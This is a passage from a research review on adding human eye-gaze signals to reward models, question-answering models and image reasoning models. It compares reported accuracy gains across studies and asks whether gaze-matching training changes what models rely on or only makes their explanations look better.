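They tested three base models on two collections of human preferences, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. They also tested models trained on OASST1 on the RewardBench benchmark. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred response higher, first without gaze and then with the best way of adding it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

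| Base model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 → 70.2 | 54.7 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 → 71.5 | 53.3 → 62.4 | 50.9 → 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 → 71.0 | 54.1 → 58.7 | 41.2 → 60.5 |

Picking the best variant slightly overstates the gaze models' advantage, but every variant beat the model without gaze on all three tests. The gains are also larger than most gains from gaze in question answering.

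However, the models without gaze were barely better than guessing on HelpSteer2, and two of the three were worse than guessing on RewardBench. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a 46.9% relative improvement for Mistral on RewardBench, from 41.2 to 60.5, but random guessing would already have been a 21% improvement on 41.2. They attribute the weak results without gaze partly to the small models and datasets, and they didn't try to compete with the best reward models.

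It is also unclear what the gaze inputs contribute. A program calculated them from the same text that the reward model already receives, not from people reading the responses, so they can't contain information about what a person found confusing or convincing. At most, they highlight properties such as length and rarity in a form that is easier for the model to use.

Adding gaze also gives the reward model extra parameters and, in one of the two methods, a longer input. To find out whether these explain the gains, researchers could put word length or random numbers through the same network in place of gaze. If the gains come from knowledge of human reading, the reward model with predicted gaze should beat both of these versions.

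### Spreading gaze over nearby words

Lee and colleagues took this method further in November 2026. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they are fixating, more to the right than to the left in English. So the researchers spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors. A piece of text at position *i* receives time from position *j* in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

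The width σ can differ between the left and right sides, and the reward model learns both values during training. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on OASST1 over six runs. The last column gives the standard deviation across those runs.

| Treatment of predicted reading time | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Left on its original word | 69.2 | 4.9 |
| Spread evenly over nearby words | 70.2 | 1.2 |
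| Spread in a fixed shape, wider to the right | 71.5 | 2.3 |
| Spread with one learned width for both sides | 74.2 | 1.9 |
| Spread with separate learned widths | 74.8 | 1.3 |

The first row already includes gaze, so this comparison doesn't show how much gaze helps compared with leaving it out.

The resemblance to human vision doesn't seem to matter much either. Learning a separate width for each side scored only 0.6 points higher than using one shared width, less than the variation between runs. On OASST1, the learned width was larger on the right, as in human readers. On HelpSteer2, it was larger on the left, even though people read the English responses in both datasets from left to right.

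The best OASST1 setting spreads each piece of text's predicted time over its neighbors, with average widths of 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. At those widths, a piece in the middle of a passage keeps only about 19% of its own predicted time, and the piece after it receives nearly as much. The reward model therefore did best after losing most of the detail about which word people would look at longest.

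Smoothing may help by making the predictions less noisy. Lee and colleagues suggest that without it, a single word with a very high predicted time could distort the model's results. The much smaller standard deviations in the lower rows support this explanation. Smoothing is a reasonable way to improve a reward model, but it gives little evidence that gaze on single words contains valuable information about a person's judgment.

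Real gaze could be more useful than predicted gaze here. For the *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they compared chatbot responses and chose the better one. They found that people read preferred and rejected responses differently. Researchers could use these recordings to test whether a reward model gains more from a reader's own gaze than from predicted gaze, though 24 readers is a small number for training a model.

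### Using gaze as a suggestion

The clearest evidence on how to use real gaze comes from questions about images. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, November 2026) recorded where people looked as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded scenes. They gave these fixations to a large model, which wrote out its reasoning step by step and linked each step to a point in the image. They then trained a smaller model to imitate this reasoning and, in a second stage, rewarded it mainly for right answers.

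The researchers varied how closely the written reasoning had to follow the fixations. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, which was 55.5% before any of this training.

| Use of gaze in the written reasoning | After imitation | After rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A step for every fixation | 55.9 | 65.3 |
| Steps only for selected fixations | 62.8 | 67.3 |
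| Fixations as suggestions, with other places allowed | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 68.8 |

Training the model to account for every fixation gave worse results than training it without gaze. People look at some things only to reject them, and they look back at others because they have forgotten what they saw. A model trained to account for all these looks learns to keep returning to the same parts of the image. When the researchers shuffled the fixations between images, the every-fixation method scored 55.8%, almost exactly the same as with each image's own fixations.

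Using gaze as a suggestion improved answers by 1.1 points over using no gaze, but this gain disappeared after the second stage. The model's reasoning was still easier to check, because the locations it gave were on or near the thing it was describing 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the model without gaze.

For text, this suggests giving a capable model the passage, the question and the words readers dwelt on, and letting it decide which words belong in a written explanation. The model could include "its", even if every reader skipped it, because the answer depends on that word, and leave out "1946" if readers looked at it only to reject it. A smaller model could then learn from the explanations that led to right answers.

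Malmaud's method is less flexible. The gaze loss penalizes any difference from the readers' shares, whether people lingered on a word because it mattered or because it was rare. A low α reduces the penalty for every word equally, so it doesn't help the model separate useful looks from irrelevant ones.

### Can gaze help a model that already answers well?

The benefit of gaze seems to shrink as a model is trained more on the task. In the OneStop experiment, information-seeking gaze added 17.6 points to the Large model's score without RACE training and 2.1 points with it. On RACE's own questions, gaze raised the RACE-trained model's score only from 82.9% to 83.0%.

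Ordinary question data also helped more than gaze. A Large model trained on RACE but not on OneStop answered 85.8% of OneStop questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for one trained on OneStop's questions and gaze but not on RACE. The difference was larger for the Base model, at 68.5% against 57.1%. For a weak question-answering model, collecting more questions is therefore a better first step than collecting gaze data.

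*ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in four models trained to answer yes-or-no questions about charts while matching their attention to human gaze. Three gained 1.19 to 2.56 percentage points over the same training without gaze. The fourth, which had already trained on about 123,000 charts, gained 0.18 points, which was not significant.

The largest of the four models, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most, but size alone didn't determine the benefit. The fourth model differed from the others in its training on charts. Salamatian and colleagues suspect that this training had already given it an effective way of distributing attention, though one harder for people to interpret.

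None of these experiments tested gaze on text questions with the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable than RoBERTa. OneStop leaves little room for improvement, since RoBERTa with gaze already reached 88.0%, slightly above the 86.9% that information-seeking readers achieved in the laboratory. Gaze could still help with harder reading tasks, such as finding the relevant clause in a long contract. But gaze is hardest to record on those tasks, and a good model may be better than a hurried reader at finding the relevant text.

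Gaze data is more promising for languages or subjects where questions are scarce and a small model has to run cheaply. The OneStop results suggest that gaze would help there, and that a project should first try question similarity and existing gaze recordings, which cost almost nothing and provide most of the gain.

### Does the model start to rely on the right words?

Training a model on human rationales would be worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy if it made the model answer for better reasons. Ideally, a model trained on where readers look would rely on the words "kept its lamp" to answer "Ada Morley", rather than choosing that name just because the question begins with "Who".

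Malmaud's method doesn't guarantee this. The model predicts gaze and answers questions from the same representations, but it could use some of the numbers in them to predict that people look at "kept" and others to pick the only name in the passage. Both losses would be low, even though the answer didn't depend on "kept its lamp".

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested a more direct method, training a model to produce explanations that match human rationales. They used images, which let them control what the model could rely on. Each image showed an item of clothing against a photographic background, and the model had to identify the item. The rationale was the outline of the clothing.

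The researchers then added misleading clues. In some training sets, a colored square in the corner usually matched a particular type of clothing. In others, the background or overall color of the image did. A model could do well in training by learning these clues, but it would fail when the researchers made them random at test time.

They compared two ways of using the rationale. The first changes the explanation by penalizing the model during training when its importance scores fall outside the clothing, or rewarding it when they match the outline. The second changes the image, for instance by removing everything but the clothing before training.

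| Method | Largest average gain in accuracy with random clues | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Match the explanation to the rationale | 1.6 points | Explanations look better to people |
| Train on the rationale alone | 4.8 points | The model relies more on the clothing |

Matching the explanations raised the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average. The explanations improved far more than the model's behavior did. Training on the clothing alone worked best when the clue was easy to separate from the clothing, as with the colored square. It helped less when the clue was the color of the whole image, because removing the background left that color on the clothing.

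The researchers also checked whether importance scores correctly predicted which parts of an image would change the model's output. Neither method reliably improved these predictions. In some cases, a model came to rely more on the clothing while its explanations became less faithful.

These are small image models with artificial clues, so the effect sizes may not carry over to text. But the main problem should carry over. A loss that rewards agreement with people can fall without the model changing what it relies on. Gaze is also a noisier target than the exact outline of a shirt.

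Researchers could adapt the more successful method to question answering fairly directly, by training a model on the critical span alone and also training it to be unsure when the span is missing. Hand-marked spans would probably suit this better than gaze, because RoBERTa can answer OneStop questions just as well from the critical span as from the whole paragraph. Keeping only the words that people looked at longest would often remove short but necessary words.

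Researchers could test whether any such training worked by changing the supporting words in each passage and counting how often each model keeps its answer. They should run the same test on a model trained with gaze from unrelated newspaper articles, because that gaze raised accuracy even though it contained no information about which words support an answer.
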